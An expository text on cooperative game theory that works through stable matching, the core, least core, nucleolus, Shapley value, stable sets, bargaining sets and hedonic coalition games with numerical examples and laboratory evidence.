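Sometimes the two sides cannot bargain over money, as when hospitals fix the wages of new doctors in advance. In 1962, the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a procedure that finds a core outcome in this case too. Suppose that three doctors and three hospitals with one post each rank one another as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
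|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | City | Lake | Hill |
| Ben | City | Hill | Lake |
| Cora | Hill | Lake | City |
| City | Cora | Ann | Ben |
| Lake | Ann | Cora | Ben |
| Hill | Ben | Cora | Ann |

Each doctor applies to their first choice. Each hospital provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. Hospitals can drop a doctor they have kept if one they rank higher applies, so the procedure is called *deferred acceptance*.

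1. Ann and Ben apply to City, and Cora applies to Hill. City keeps Ann and rejects Ben. Hill keeps Cora.
2. Ben applies to Hill, which keeps him and rejects Cora.
3. Cora applies to Lake, which has a free post. Nobody is left to apply, so Ann goes to City, Ben to Hill and Cora to Lake.

No doctor applies to the same hospital twice, so the procedure always ends. The result is *stable*, which means that no doctor and hospital both prefer each other to their assigned partners. If a doctor prefers another hospital, they must have applied there and lost the place to someone the hospital ranked higher. A hospital only replaces a doctor with one it prefers, so it still prefers the doctor it has. Larger coalitions cannot object either, because any arrangement that made all its members better off would include a doctor and a hospital who both gained by pairing up.

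A stable matching is guaranteed to exist only because the market has two separate sides. If any two people can pair up, as roommates can, there may be no stable matching.

If the hospitals made the offers instead, City would choose Cora, Lake would choose Ann and Hill would choose Ben, and each doctor would accept their only offer. This matching is also stable, and every hospital gets its first choice, but Ann and Cora do worse than when the doctors applied. Gale and Shapley proved that every member of the proposing side does at least as well as in any other stable matching. The house market likewise has a price list that is best for all the owners.

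Economists have also proved that proposers cannot gain by departing from their true preferences. In a laboratory experiment by Echenique, Wilson and Yariv (2016), participants often did so anyway, skipping potential partners. Only 48% of outcomes were stable, and most of those were the stable matching best for the receiving side.

The hospital example shows how skipping can have both effects. Suppose Ann thinks that City would reject her and applies to Lake first. City then keeps Ben, Hill keeps Cora and the procedure stops, although Ann and City would prefer each other to their matches. If instead every doctor applied first to the hospital that ranked them highest, they would reach the stable matching that is best for the hospitals. The receivers in the experiment could sometimes have gained by turning down acceptable partners, but they rarely did so.

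### One shoe too many

Suppose 1,000 people each own a left shoe, 1,001 people each own a right shoe, and a pair sells for $10. Together the 2,001 owners can earn $10,000. If any one right-shoe owner leaves, the rest can still earn $10,000, so the only core allocation gives each left-shoe owner $10 and each right-shoe owner nothing. If one more left-shoe owner joined, the core would include every split of the $10 between left-shoe and right-shoe owners, from (10, 0) to (0, 10), with the same split for every pair. If two more joined, the right-shoe owners would get everything.

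Critics object that one shoe in 2,000 should not matter this much, and that people who might earn nothing would find a way to resist. For example, the right-shoe owners could agree not to sell for less than $4. Shapley and Shubik made a similar criticism of their own house market, where the core does not reflect the sellers' power to stop all trade. They concluded that the core is an unsatisfactory basis for a theory of bargaining because it reflects what a coalition can do but not what it can prevent.

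The defence is that each member of an agreement to hold out for $4 has a reason to break it. One right-shoe owner will be left without a buyer and would rather sell for $3 than earn nothing. Someone else then loses their buyer and offers to sell for $2, and the undercutting can continue until the price is close to $0. A competitive market reaches the same result, because at any positive price more right shoes are for sale than buyers can use.

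The extreme result also depends on the traders being identical. When traders value the good differently, adding or removing one person shifts the price slightly. Shapley and Shubik analyse a horse market devised by the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, in which eight sellers and ten buyers value a horse at between $10 and $30. Five horses are sold at a single price between $21 and $21.50. If the buyer with the fifth-highest valuation left, the price range would move only to between $20 and $21.

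Laboratory experiments have tested whether people actually undercut each other. Yan and Friedman (2008), in *An Experiment on the Core*, described a market like the shoe example, in which identical buyers and identical sellers each trade a single unit and the core gives the whole surplus to the side with fewer members. Yan, Friedman and Munro (2016), in *An experiment on a core controversy*, tested this prediction under several sets of trading rules, including some that made collusion easier. Successful collusion was fairly rare and became rarer over time, even under those rules. The smaller side usually took a disproportionate share of the surplus, though not all of it. The results support the argument about undercutting more than the exact prediction that the larger side gets nothing.

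*Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* reports experiments in a market where buyers and sellers both call out prices and the competitive equilibrium gives very unequal earnings. Prices converged on the equilibrium even when participants knew everyone's values and costs, but not when some traders had market power.

*Decentralized Matching with Transfers* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found less undercutting in markets where people bargain one to one. Three participants on one side faced four on the other, and two of the four were interchangeable. Only one of these two could be in the best pairing, so the core gives both of them nothing. Yet fewer than 1% of these players who found a partner earned nothing, and in the first round of experiments they often earned about as much as they would have without a competitor. He, Wu and colleagues explain this with a bargaining model in which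 each of the two holds back because undercutting would start a price war that left both with nothing. Holding back may be much easier for two rivals than for 1,001 shoe owners.

### When an equal split is stable

The same experimenters also studied markets with three participants on each side, where the core allows many divisions of the surplus. Participants could offer anyone on the other side any split of the pair's surplus, and they could leave a partner for a better offer until the market closed. The core included an equal split within every pair of the best matching in two of the four markets, but not in the other two. For example, one market had these surpluses.

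| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 90 | 80 | **70** |
| Row 2 | 80 | **60** | 40 |
| Row 3 | **70** | 40 | 10 |

The best matching, in bold, earns 200. If its pairs split equally, the players in row 1 and column 1 get 35 each, but they could earn 90 together. To keep them apart, their partners must together accept less than half of what the two pairs earn.

Under standard theory, whether an equal split is stable should make no difference, since every market has stable outcomes and players should find one. In the first set of experiments, which had a three-minute time limit, outcomes were stable in 76% and 54% of rounds in the two markets where an equal split was stable, and in 7% and 5% in the two where it was not. When the market stayed open until 30 seconds passed without a new proposal, the rates were 86% and 74% against 16% and 2%. Even in the least successful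 market, participants earned 84% of the possible surplus under the time limit and 91% without it.

The core's success in the first two markets is therefore weak evidence that people look for core outcomes, since people who simply split equally would reach the same outcomes. Fairness need not be the reason for equal splits. In a model by He and colleagues, two patient bargainers who take turns making offers split equally if neither has a good enough alternative elsewhere. If one of them does, the model predicts unequal shares. Its predictions came close to the average payoffs in all four markets.

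*Paying to Match* (Agranov, Dianat and colleagues, 2025) studies matching markets in which people do not know who their best partners are. The 192 participants, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, traded in markets with a low, a medium and a high type on each side. In some markets, the best matching paired each type with its equal, and an equal split was stable. In others, the best matching paired low types with high types and the two medium types with each other. An equal split was unstable there because it gave the two high types 28 each, and they could earn 72 together.

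Participants had full information in half the sessions. In the rest, they knew the three amounts they could earn but not which partner went with which amount, and they found out only when someone accepted an offer.

| Best matching | Information | Reached the best matching | Stable | Within 5 tokens of stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal types | Full | 94% | 78% | 93% |
| Low with high | Full | 73% | 14% | 58% |
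| Equal types | Limited | 84% | 54% | 78% |
| Low with high | Limited | 39% | 3% | 19% |

The last column counts markets that reached the best matching and in which no pair could have gained more than 5 tokens by switching. Participants with full information usually found the right partners, but they often failed to agree on shares that would keep other pairs from forming. Insisting on equal splits does not explain these failures, because in the low-with-high markets it would have led equal types to pair up and earn 128 tokens in total. Participants with full information earned 157.5 on average out of a possible 160.

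Missing facts alone cannot explain all the damage done by limited information. By the end of 88% of the equal-type markets and 95% of the low-with-high markets, everyone on at least one side had learned what they could earn with each possible partner. Someone could therefore recognise any deal that would make a pair better off, yet many such deals were not made. Agranov and colleagues find that behaviour fits a simple rule: people aim for a payoff that seems reasonable for their type and mostly stop searching once they have it.

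## When the core is empty: weaker tests of stability

The core often comes close to predicting a price in a market with many small traders, but in the 100–90–70 game it is empty and predicts nothing. Three firms in that position would still reach some outcome, and they would have a core if they had only 10 more to share. Defenders of the core therefore keep the idea that nobody should gain by leaving, and ask what small change to the game would make a stable allocation possible.

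### A cost of leaving

Leaving the grand coalition usually brings some loss, such as legal fees or a damaged reputation. Suppose any coalition that leaves loses an amount ε. It gains by leaving only if its worth exceeds its members' current total payoff by more than ε. An allocation x of v(N) is then stable if x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S smaller than the grand coalition. The set of these allocations is the *ε-core*, which Shapley and Shubik introduced.

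In the 100–90–70 game, the pairs' three conditions add up to 2 × 120 ≥ 260 − 3ε, so ε must be at least 20/3, or about 6.67. The *least core* is the ε-core for the smallest ε that leaves it non-empty. Here it contains only the allocation (56.67, 36.67, 26.67), which gives every pair 6.67 less than it could earn alone. If leaving cost 10, the stable allocations would form a small triangle around this one.

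A game with a nonempty core also has a least core if we let ε fall below zero, which means paying a bonus to any coalition that leaves. In the 90–70–50 game, some allocation remains stable as long as the bonus to a pair is at most 10. At 10, the only stable allocation is (60, 40, 20).

How large the cost of leaving must be depends on how it is charged. Shapley and Shubik also defined a version in which each departing member pays ε, and in this game 3.33 per member is enough. *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs* (Zou, Uetz and colleagues, 2023) describes a third version, by Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern, which sets the cost as a percentage for players who share a bill. If we apply this to the three firms, a pair that leaves must lose about 7.7% of its worth for any allocation to be stable, and at that level the only stable allocation is (55.38, 36.92, 27.69).

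The least core is never empty, but the smallest ε that works may differ from the firms' actual cost of leaving. If leaving costs a pair only 2, some pair still gains by rejecting the allocation (56.67, 36.67, 26.67). That allocation only minimizes the largest gain any pair can get by leaving.

### A subsidy for staying

Someone outside the game may want the players to stay together, as a government might want firms to share a research programme. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) studies an outsider who pays the players a bonus only if they all cooperate. The *cost of stability* is the smallest bonus that makes the core non-empty. In the 100–90–70 game it is 10, and the firms then share 130 as (60, 40, 30).

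This subsidy is three times the 3.33 per member in the second version of the ε-core. Zou and colleagues show that in every game with an empty core, the cost of stability is likewise the number of players times the smallest cost per member. Charging each player 3.33 for leaving has the same effect on their choice as paying each player 3.33 for staying.

Zou and colleagues reverse the calculation to find how much an authority could tax a stable group before some of its members would rather leave. In the 90–70–50 game, the firms need a total of 105 to keep any pair from leaving, so the authority could take up to 15 of the 120. At that maximum, the firms would have to split the remaining 105 as (55, 35, 15).

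Stabilizing the majority game takes a subsidy of half the prize, because every player must receive half. Bachrach and colleagues prove that in a superadditive game with n players, the subsidy needed is at most (√n − 1) times the worth of the grand coalition, and that some games come close to this limit.

The smallest game in the family used to show this has seven players. A coalition wins a prize of 1 if it contains one of the trios 124, 235, 346, 457, 561, 672 or 713. Any two of these trios share a player, so two separate coalitions can never both win, and the game is superadditive. For stability, each trio must receive at least 1. Each player belongs to three of the seven trios, so the players need at least 7/3 in total. Paying each player 1/3 meets this minimum, but the outsider must add 4/3, which is more than the prize.

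Paying parties by their votes also stabilises a parliament, though it can cost more than necessary. If each party receives its votes divided by the number needed to win, up to a maximum of 1, no coalition gains by leaving. Bachrach and colleagues prove that the total payment is at most twice the minimum needed for stability. In Kalai's parliament, where a law needs 50 votes, the parties with 12, 38 and 49 votes would receive 0.24, 0.76 and 0.98, a total of 1.98. Paying each party 0.5, a total of 1.5, would be enough.

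If the outsider wants only one pair to stay together, the cheapest method may be to pay the player who is left out. Suppose a government wants A and B to pair up in the 100–90–70 game. If C gets nothing, C can offer A almost 90 and B almost 70, so A and B need 160 between them, which is 60 more than they earn. But if the government pays C 30, A and B can split their 100 as 60 and 40, and C cannot profitably lure either away. The subsidy falls from 60 to 30. Bachrach and colleagues make the same point with the majority game, where the cost falls from 1 to a half.

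### Letting smaller coalitions form

The players may also split into separate coalitions. Aumann and Drèze (1974), in *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures*, define a core for any given coalition structure. In this core, each coalition in the structure divides exactly its own worth among its members, and no coalition can block the result, including one with members from different coalitions in the structure.

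Letting players split into separate coalitions can restore stability when the grand coalition is wasteful. Suppose that any two of four workers can do a job worth 1, and that a coalition of any size can do only one job. All four together earn 1, and the core is empty because any two could earn as much on their own. If they form two pairs, they earn 2 in total and can take a half each. Any two workers, even from different pairs, then already have the 1 they could earn together, so no group can gain by leaving.

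The game of the four workers is not superadditive, because two pairs have less total worth if they merge. Aumann and Drèze explain that this can happen when antitrust law forbids a merger, or when two farmers who merge and share the proceeds each work less carefully than they did on their own land.

If a superadditive game has an empty core, allowing smaller coalitions cannot give it a non-empty one. Aumann and Drèze prove that if the core for some coalition structure is not empty, it equals the core of the game's *superadditive cover*, in which each coalition may split into parts and pool what the parts earn. A superadditive game is its own cover, because merging coalitions never reduces their total worth. The 100–90–70 game is superadditive and has an empty core, so its core is empty for every coalition structure. For example, if A and B form a pair, C gets nothing, and A and B would again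 need a total of 160 to be safe from C's offers.

Where a core exists, competition between coalitions equalises pay. Aumann and Drèze imagine universities that each employ at most one game theorist, with all game theorists equally useful to any university. If one were paid less than another, the better-paid one's colleagues could hire the cheaper theorist instead and share the saving. All game theorists therefore earn the same in the core.

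### The nucleolus and the Shapley value

The core often contains many allocations or none, but a court or an accountant dividing a sum needs exactly one. The *nucleolus*, which David Schmeidler proposed in 1969, extends the reasoning behind the least core until only one allocation remains.

The nucleolus is based on the *excess* of a coalition, v(S) − x(S), which is how much more the coalition could earn alone than its members receive. A coalition with a positive excess has a reason to leave, while the size of a negative excess is how much the coalition would lose by leaving. The nucleolus makes the largest excess as small as possible. Among the allocations that achieve this, it makes the second-largest excess as small as possible, and so on.

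In both three-firm games, the first step is enough to find the nucleolus because the least core contains only one allocation. The later steps matter in a game where A and B earn 90 as a pair, all three firms earn 120, and no other coalition earns anything. Giving C 15 leaves the pair and C each with 15 more than they could earn alone, and any other amount would reduce one of these surpluses. This leaves 105 for A and B to divide. Since each would earn nothing alone, the next step splits it equally, and the nucleolus gives each of them 52.5.

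Schmeidler proved that the nucleolus always contains exactly one allocation. If two different allocations had equally good lists of excesses, their average would have a better list, because if a coalition's excess differed between the two, its excess under the average would be below the larger of the two.

The *Shapley value* is based on what each player contributes instead of on threats to leave. It gives each player their average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the players could arrive. In the 90–70–50 game, A's marginal contributions over the six orders are 0, 0, 90, 70, 70 and 70, which average 50. B's average is 40 and C's is 30.

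Shapley derived this rule in 1953 from four conditions:

- The payoffs add up to the worth of the grand coalition.
- Players whose roles in the game are identical receive the same.
- A player who never adds anything to any coalition receives nothing.
- If two games are combined by adding up their worths, each player receives the sum of their payoffs in the two games.

Only one rule satisfies all four conditions. To see why, we can split the 90–70–50 game into simpler games. The first pays 90 to any coalition that includes A and B, the second pays 70 to any that includes A and C, and the third pays 50 to any that includes B and C. Together these give the grand coalition 210, so a fourth game subtracts 90 from its payoff. In each game, the players it depends on have identical roles and anyone else adds nothing, so the conditions require those players to split the payoff equally. Adding A's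 shares gives 45 + 35 − 30 = 50. The same method works for any game.

The fourth condition is the hardest to defend. It makes the rule easy to calculate, but people who negotiate two matters together may use an advantage in one to gain in the other.

In the 90–70–50 game, the nucleolus is (60, 40, 20) and the Shapley value is (50, 40, 30). The nucleolus is the division that gives coalitions the least reason to leave, while the Shapley value gives each player the average value their participation adds. A cost accountant may prefer the Shapley value, but someone trying to hold a group together should care more about the nucleolus.

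The nucleolus lies in the core whenever the core is not empty. No coalition has a positive excess at a core allocation. Since the nucleolus makes the largest excess as small as possible, no coalition can have a positive excess at the nucleolus either.

The Shapley value has no such guarantee. In the 90–70–50 game it lies on the edge of the core, since A and B receive exactly the 90 that they could earn alone. If A and B could earn 96 instead, the game would still have a core, but the Shapley value would be (51, 41, 28). A and B would then receive 92 and gain by leaving. C adds only 24 when joining A and B, but the Shapley value averages over all orders of arrival, so it also counts the 70 that C adds when joining A alone. In a convex game, giving each player what they add in any order of arrival produces a core allocation, so the average is in the core too.

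The two methods also split a pair's earnings differently when other partners are available. Aumann and Drèze extend both methods to a given coalition structure and prove that the Shapley value is then computed for each coalition as if it were alone. So if A and B form a pair in the 100–90–70 game, they get 50 each. The nucleolus also depends on what each could earn with C, and gives A 60 and B 40.

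One illustration of the nucleolus involves professors in one country who could earn more abroad. If each professor's salary abroad does not depend on how many others leave, then under the nucleolus each receives that salary minus the same deduction. For example, if three professors could earn 100, 80 and 60 abroad and their country has 180 to pay them, they receive 80, 60 and 40.

The nucleolus treats an excess of 10 as equally serious whether two people or fifty would share it. *A Course in Game Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1994) raises a related problem with the kernel, which also compares excesses. Such comparisons make sense only if we can meaningfully compare one player's payoffs with another's. The core does not need this assumption, because each player in a departing coalition compares only their own payoffs.

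### Stable sets

Some theorists respond to an empty core by changing which objections count. In the 100–90–70 game, A and B may not object to equal shares if they foresee that C can break up their pair.

The oldest of these concepts is von Neumann and Morgenstern's *stable set*. An allocation x *dominates* an allocation y if every member of some coalition S gets more in x than in y, and S can achieve its x payoffs alone, meaning x(S) is at most v(S). A stable set has *internal stability*, meaning that none of its allocations dominates another, and *external stability*, meaning that some allocation inside it dominates each one outside it.

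In the majority game, the three equal splits between two players, (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½), form a stable set. They are internally stable because moving from one split to another benefits only one player, who cannot win alone. They are externally stable because in any other division of the prize, at least two players get less than half, since two players with half each would give one of the three splits. Those two players both prefer to split the prize equally between themselves.

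Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted a stable set as a standard of behaviour that a society accepts. Suppose A and B have agreed on a half each, and C offers A 0.6 to switch, keeping 0.4. If A accepts, B and C can agree on a half each, leaving A with nothing. In a society where people expect equal splits between two partners, A has reason to refuse an offer that looks better.

Other stable sets discriminate against one player. Suppose society fixes C's share at 0.1 and lets A and B divide the other 0.9 in any way. These allocations form a stable set. None dominates another, because C's share is fixed and whatever A gains, B loses. If some other allocation gives C more than 0.1, A and B together have less than 0.9, and both can gain by splitting 0.9 between them. If it gives C less than 0.1, at least one of A and B has less than 0.9. C can offer 0.9 to whichever has less and keep 0.1, so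 both gain. The same argument works for any fixed share below a half.

In any division of the prize, at least one player gets less than half, and some standard fixes that player's share at exactly that amount. Every division therefore belongs to some stable set, so the theory rules out none of them unless we know which standard a society follows.

The 100–90–70 game has many stable sets too. Payoffs of (60, 40, 30) would satisfy every pair, but they add up to 130 and only 120 is available. In each of the allocations (60, 40, 20), (60, 30, 30) and (50, 40, 30), two firms receive their amounts from this list and the third takes what is left of the 120. A stable set consists of these three allocations and a path from each, along which the third firm's payoff falls to zero as the other two firms' payoffs rise. The paths can take many shapes, and each choice gives a different stable set. *Equal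 division among the few* (Funaki, Sol and Willinger, 2021) describes the symmetric version for three identical players who earn 260 as a pair and 300 together. In that stable set, two players receive equal amounts and the third receives between 0 and 40.

When a game has a core, every stable set contains it, because nothing dominates a core allocation and external stability requires a stable set to dominate every allocation it leaves out. The core alone may not be a stable set. In the 90–70–50 game, no core allocation dominates (30, 55, 35). B and C both get more there than in any core allocation, so only A would gain by moving to the core, and A earns nothing alone. A stable set for this game therefore adds two paths from the core's corners at (40, 50, 30) and (70, 20, 30) to the edges of the triangle of all possible allocations. *A characterization of the von Neumann and Morgenstern stable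 set* (2026) finds a similar gap in two-sided matching markets and describes the only way to enlarge the core that restores external stability without losing internal stability.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern regarded existence as a basic requirement for a solution. Three-player games always have a stable set, but larger games may not. In 1968 William Lucas published a ten-player game that has no stable set, even though its core is not empty. *Internal Closedness and von Neumann-Morgenstern Stability in Matching Theory* (2022) gives an example in a simpler setting, where people choose roommates and no stable set exists.

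These difficulties help explain why the core, although it is the newer idea, has overshadowed stable sets, as Chander (2015) observes. Another criticism is that domination ignores the objections that may follow the first one. Chander and other theorists have redefined stable sets for players who foresee where a chain of objections will end.

### The bargaining set

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler proposed a different test of objections in 1964. In their *bargaining set*, one member of a coalition complains about another's share, and the other may answer. Osborne and Rubinstein define the two moves as follows, for players i and j and an allocation x:

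- An *objection* of i against j is a coalition S that includes i but not j, together with a division of v(S) that gives every member of S more than x does.
- A *counter-objection* of j is a coalition T that includes j but not i, together with a division of v(T). It must match the objection's offer to anyone who is in both coalitions, and give the other members at least what they have in x.

An objection is *justified* if the other player has no counter-objection. The bargaining set contains the allocations to which nobody has a justified objection.

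Suppose that A and B form a pair in the 100–90–70 game and take 50 each. A can object by proposing to pair with C and split their 90, with 55 for A and 35 for C. To answer, B would have to give C at least 35 and keep at least 50, but B and C earn only 70 together. A's objection is therefore justified, and the equal split fails the test.

At a 60–40 split, A can again object by making C an offer, but A must keep more than 60, which leaves less than 30 for C. B can match any such offer and still keep 40. If B objects first, A can match B's offer to C and still keep 60. The table shows the most that A and B could each offer C without reducing their own share.

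| A and B's split | Most A can offer C | Most B can offer C | Who has a justified objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 40 | 20 | A |
| 60–40 | 30 | 30 | nobody |
| 70–30 | 20 | 40 | B |

Only the 60–40 split between A and B survives. By the same reasoning, A and C would split their 90 into 60 and 30, and B and C would split their 70 into 40 and 30. If all three firms work together, the bargaining set contains only (56.67, 36.67, 26.67), which is also the nucleolus. Osborne and Rubinstein show that in the majority game, the bargaining set for all three players contains only the allocation that gives each player a third.

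A core allocation faces no objections, so the bargaining set always contains the core. The two sets are identical in the 90–70–50 game, and *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (2026) reports that they are identical in every convex game. Unlike the core, the bargaining set is never empty, because it always contains the nucleolus.

The bargaining set can also give something to traders whom competition leaves with nothing in the core. Osborne and Rubinstein include an example as an exercise. Suppose two people own two left shoes each, three people own one right shoe each, and a pair sells for $10. There is one left shoe too many, so the core gives the left-shoe owners nothing and each right-shoe owner $10. In the bargaining set, owners of the same kind of shoe receive equal payoffs, but each left-shoe owner can receive anything from nothing to $15.

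The bargaining set can also leave a range of outcomes in a simple voting game. In Osborne and Rubinstein's example "My aunt and I", the aunt can win a prize of 1 with any one of three other players, and the three can win it without her if they all join together. The core is empty, but the bargaining set contains the outcomes in which the three other players receive equal shares of between 1/7 and 1/5 each. If they had more than 1/5 each, the aunt could make one of them an offer that the others could not match. If they had less than 1/7 each, they could unite against her and she could not win any of them back. The nucleolus gives them 1/5 each and the aunt 2/5, while the Shapley value gives them 1/6 each and the aunt 1/2.

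The main weakness of the bargaining set is that it assumes players won't act on an objection that someone can counter. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that the definition does not derive this assumption from how players behave. When A and B split 60–40, A and C could still both gain by forming a pair. The definition treats A as deterred because B could win C back, but an impatient A might take the better offer and hope that B reacts too slowly. The counter-objection need not be stable either, since someone might be able to break up B's new pair with C.

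### Comparing the predictions

The table compares the concepts. For the cost of stability, it gives the subsidy and the allocation that the subsidy makes stable.

| Concept | What it requires | Does it always exist? | 90–70–50 game | 100–90–70 game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | No coalition can earn more on its own | No | A triangle of allocations centred on (60, 40, 20) | None |
| Least core | The strongest temptation to leave is as weak as possible | Yes | (60, 40, 20) | (56.67, 36.67, 26.67) |
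| Cost of stability | An outsider pays just enough to create a core | Yes | No subsidy needed | 10, giving (60, 40, 30) |
| Core for a coalition structure | Each coalition shares its own worth, and no coalition can block | No | The core, if all three work together | None, for any structure |
| Nucleolus | The largest excesses are as small as possible, in order | Yes, exactly one | (60, 40, 20) | (56.67, 36.67, 26.67) |
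| Shapley value | Each player receives their average marginal contribution | Yes, exactly one | (50, 40, 30) | (48.33, 38.33, 33.33) |
| Stable set | No allocation in the set dominates another, and together they dominate all the rest | No, and there are often many | The core and two paths leading from it | Many sets, such as three paths starting at (60, 40, 20), (60, 30, 30) and (50, 40, 30) |
| Bargaining set | Every objection has a counter-objection | Yes | The core | (56.67, 36.67, 26.67) if all three work together; in pairs, A gets 60, B gets 40 and C gets 30 |

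The bargaining set does not predict which coalition will form in the 100–90–70 game. A gets 60, B gets 40 and C gets 30 with either partner, so no firm has a reason to prefer one partner to the other. Each firm would get 3.33 less if all three worked together, so each would rather be in a pair, although a pair leaves the third firm with nothing.

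## Games in which players care whom they join

The bargaining set does not determine which partner A will choose. In many groups, the choice of partners is all that matters. People who share a flat, join a choir or start a band may have no earnings to divide, and they benefit from each other's company. Economists model such groups as *hedonic games*, in which each player ranks the coalitions they could belong to and cares about nothing else. Players cannot attract partners by offering a larger share, so an outcome is just a coalition structure, and the theory is about which structures would last.

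Greenberg and Drèze (1980) began this line of work in *Hedonic Coalitions*, with a model in which people care about both the goods they consume and the coalition they belong to. They found that an efficient outcome may require one coalition to give goods to another, and that only quite restrictive assumptions rule this out. Two later papers left out the goods and assumed that players care only about which coalition they belong to. Sönmez, Banerjee and Konishi (2001), in *Core in a simple coalition formation game*, looked for conditions under which the core is not empty. Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002), in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, also studied players who change coalitions one at a time.

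In this model, players do not care how outsiders group themselves. This assumption is reasonable for flatmates but not for rival parties or cartels, whose preferences must be defined over the whole coalition structure.

### Who may move, and who must agree

Four notions of stability differ in whether a player who wants to change groups needs permission from the group she would join, the group she would leave, both, or neither. Anyone can sit down at any table in a public canteen, but a club may let its members refuse a newcomer, and a partnership contract may let the other partners refuse a departure.

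| A structure is... | Who may move | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| core stable | any group, to form a coalition of its own | everyone in the group, and all of them must gain |
| Nash stable | one player, to another coalition or to be alone | nobody else |
| individually stable | one player, as above | the coalition the player joins |
| contractually individually stable | one player, as above | the coalition the player joins and the one they leave |

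In each case, a structure is stable if no permitted move makes the mover better off. In the last two rows, a coalition agrees to a move if none of its members ends up worse off. Each extra veto rules out some moves, so every Nash-stable structure is individually stable, and every individually stable structure is contractually individually stable. The core doesn't fit into this sequence, because it lets players move as a group but does not let a player join an existing coalition unilaterally.

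Suppose three colleagues, Dana, Eli and Fay, are choosing who will share an office, and there are enough rooms for any arrangement. They rank the possibilities as follows.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | with Eli | all three | alone | with Fay |
| Eli | with Dana | all three | alone | with Fay |
| Fay | with Dana | all three | with Eli | alone |

The four notions accept different structures.

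| Structure | Core | Nash | Individual | Contractual individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Dana and Eli; Fay alone | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Dana and Fay; Eli alone | no | no | no | yes |
| Eli and Fay; Dana alone | no | no | no | no |
| Everyone alone | no | no | no | no |

When Dana, Eli and Fay all share a room, no one leaves on their own, because nobody wants to be alone. But Dana and Eli would both gain by taking a room for two, so this structure is not in the core. Once they do, both have their favourite arrangement and no group can persuade either to leave, so the new structure is in the core. Fay would still like to join them, so it is not Nash stable, but it is individually stable because they would refuse.

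Dana would rather be alone than share with Fay, and can leave under the first three rules. The fourth rule lets Fay veto Dana's departure. It also lets Fay veto Eli's arrival, because Fay prefers having Dana to herself. A contractually individually stable structure can therefore include someone who would leave if allowed.

If the office allowed group moves and let anyone enter any room, the room assignments would never settle, because Dana and Eli would leave Fay, Fay would follow them, and they would leave again.

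### The roommate cycle

Sometimes no structure is in the core. Woeginger (2012), in *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation*, gives an example with three players. Suppose Gil, Hana and Ivo are looking for roommates. Gil likes Hana best, Hana likes Ivo best, and Ivo likes Gil best. Each ranks living with the other person second, living alone third, and sharing a room with both last. Each of the five possible structures has a coalition that blocks it.

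| Structure | Who blocks it | Why they gain |
|---|---|---|
| All three together | any one of them | each would rather be alone |
| Gil and Hana; Ivo alone | Hana and Ivo | Hana gets her first choice, and Ivo is no longer alone |
| Hana and Ivo; Gil alone | Ivo and Gil | Ivo gets his first choice, and Gil is no longer alone |
| Ivo and Gil; Hana alone | Gil and Hana | Gil gets his first choice, and Hana is no longer alone |
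| Everyone alone | any two of them | each would rather have a roommate |

In the majority game, the player left out can always offer someone a larger share. Here nobody has anything to offer, and the cycle comes from preferences alone. The same moves break Nash and individual stability, since the person whom the mover joins is glad to have a roommate. The three structures with a pair are stable only under the contractual notion, because the person about to lose a roommate can refuse.

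Gale and Shapley's roommate problem usually has an even number of people, all of whom must pair up. A stable pairing may not exist even with four people. Suppose that Gil, Hana and Ivo all rank Jo last, and that each of the three is the first choice of one of the other two. Whoever is paired with Jo is then the first choice of someone in the other pair, and those two will leave their partners to share with each other.

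### Preferences that guarantee a stable structure

The roommates cycle because no coalition is the favourite of all its members. Sönmez, Banerjee and Konishi showed that a stable structure must exist under the *top-coalition property*, which requires every group of players to contain a coalition that each of its members likes at least as much as any other coalition they could join within the group.

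A short procedure then builds a stable structure:

1. Find a coalition that is the favourite of all its members, and let it form.
2. Set its members aside and repeat the search among the remaining players until nobody is left.

The members of the first coalition have their best possible outcome, so they will not join any objection. The members of the second coalition have the best outcome available without the first coalition's members, so they will not join one either, and so on down to the last coalition. If players are never indifferent between coalitions, this structure is also the only core-stable one, since each coalition in turn would block any structure that left it out. In the office example, Dana and Eli are each other's first choice, so they form a pair and Fay works alone.

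The property holds whenever all the players rank coalitions by the same list, a condition that Woeginger credits to Joseph Farrell and Suzanne Scotchmer. For example, suppose each coalition of firms must split its earnings equally. In the 100–90–70 game, each member earns 50 in the pair AB, 45 in AC, 40 in the grand coalition and 35 in BC. A and B therefore pair up, leaving C alone. This outcome is stable, even though the original game has an empty core, because C can no longer offer A 55 to switch. It remains stable only while the equal-split rule holds, and the firms earn 100 in total when they could earn 120.

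Another common list ranks pairs by distance. If everyone wants the roommate who lives nearest, we can pair the two people who are closest together, then repeat with those who remain.

The top-coalition property is sufficient but not necessary for a stable partition to exist. In the earlier example with three doctors and three hospitals, no doctor and hospital ranked each other first, yet deferred acceptance produced a stable matching.

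A stable structure can also exist when players' favourites form a loop. Dinko Dimitrov and colleagues studied people who see every other person as either a friend or an enemy. Under *friend-oriented preferences*, a person prefers the coalition with more of their friends and, if the numbers are equal, the one with fewer enemies. Friendship need not be mutual. Suppose Gil's only friend is Hana, Hana's only friend is Ivo and Ivo's only friend is Gil. Gil would like to live with Hana alone, but Hana refuses because she would lose Ivo. All three living together is stable, although the roommates with the same loop of preferences never settled.

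In any game of this kind, a stable structure can be found by drawing an arrow from each player to each of their friends and grouping two players together if each can reach the other by following arrows. Woeginger proves this as follows. Suppose a coalition S objects. Arrows between groups cannot form a loop, because the groups in the loop would then be a single group, so at least one of the groups from which S takes members, G, has no arrows to the others. The players S takes from G therefore have friends in S only among themselves. If S leaves out part of G, at least one of these players has an arrow to someone left behind, and so has fewer friends than before. If S takes all of G and others too, these players have the same friends and more enemies. Either way, someone in S does not gain.

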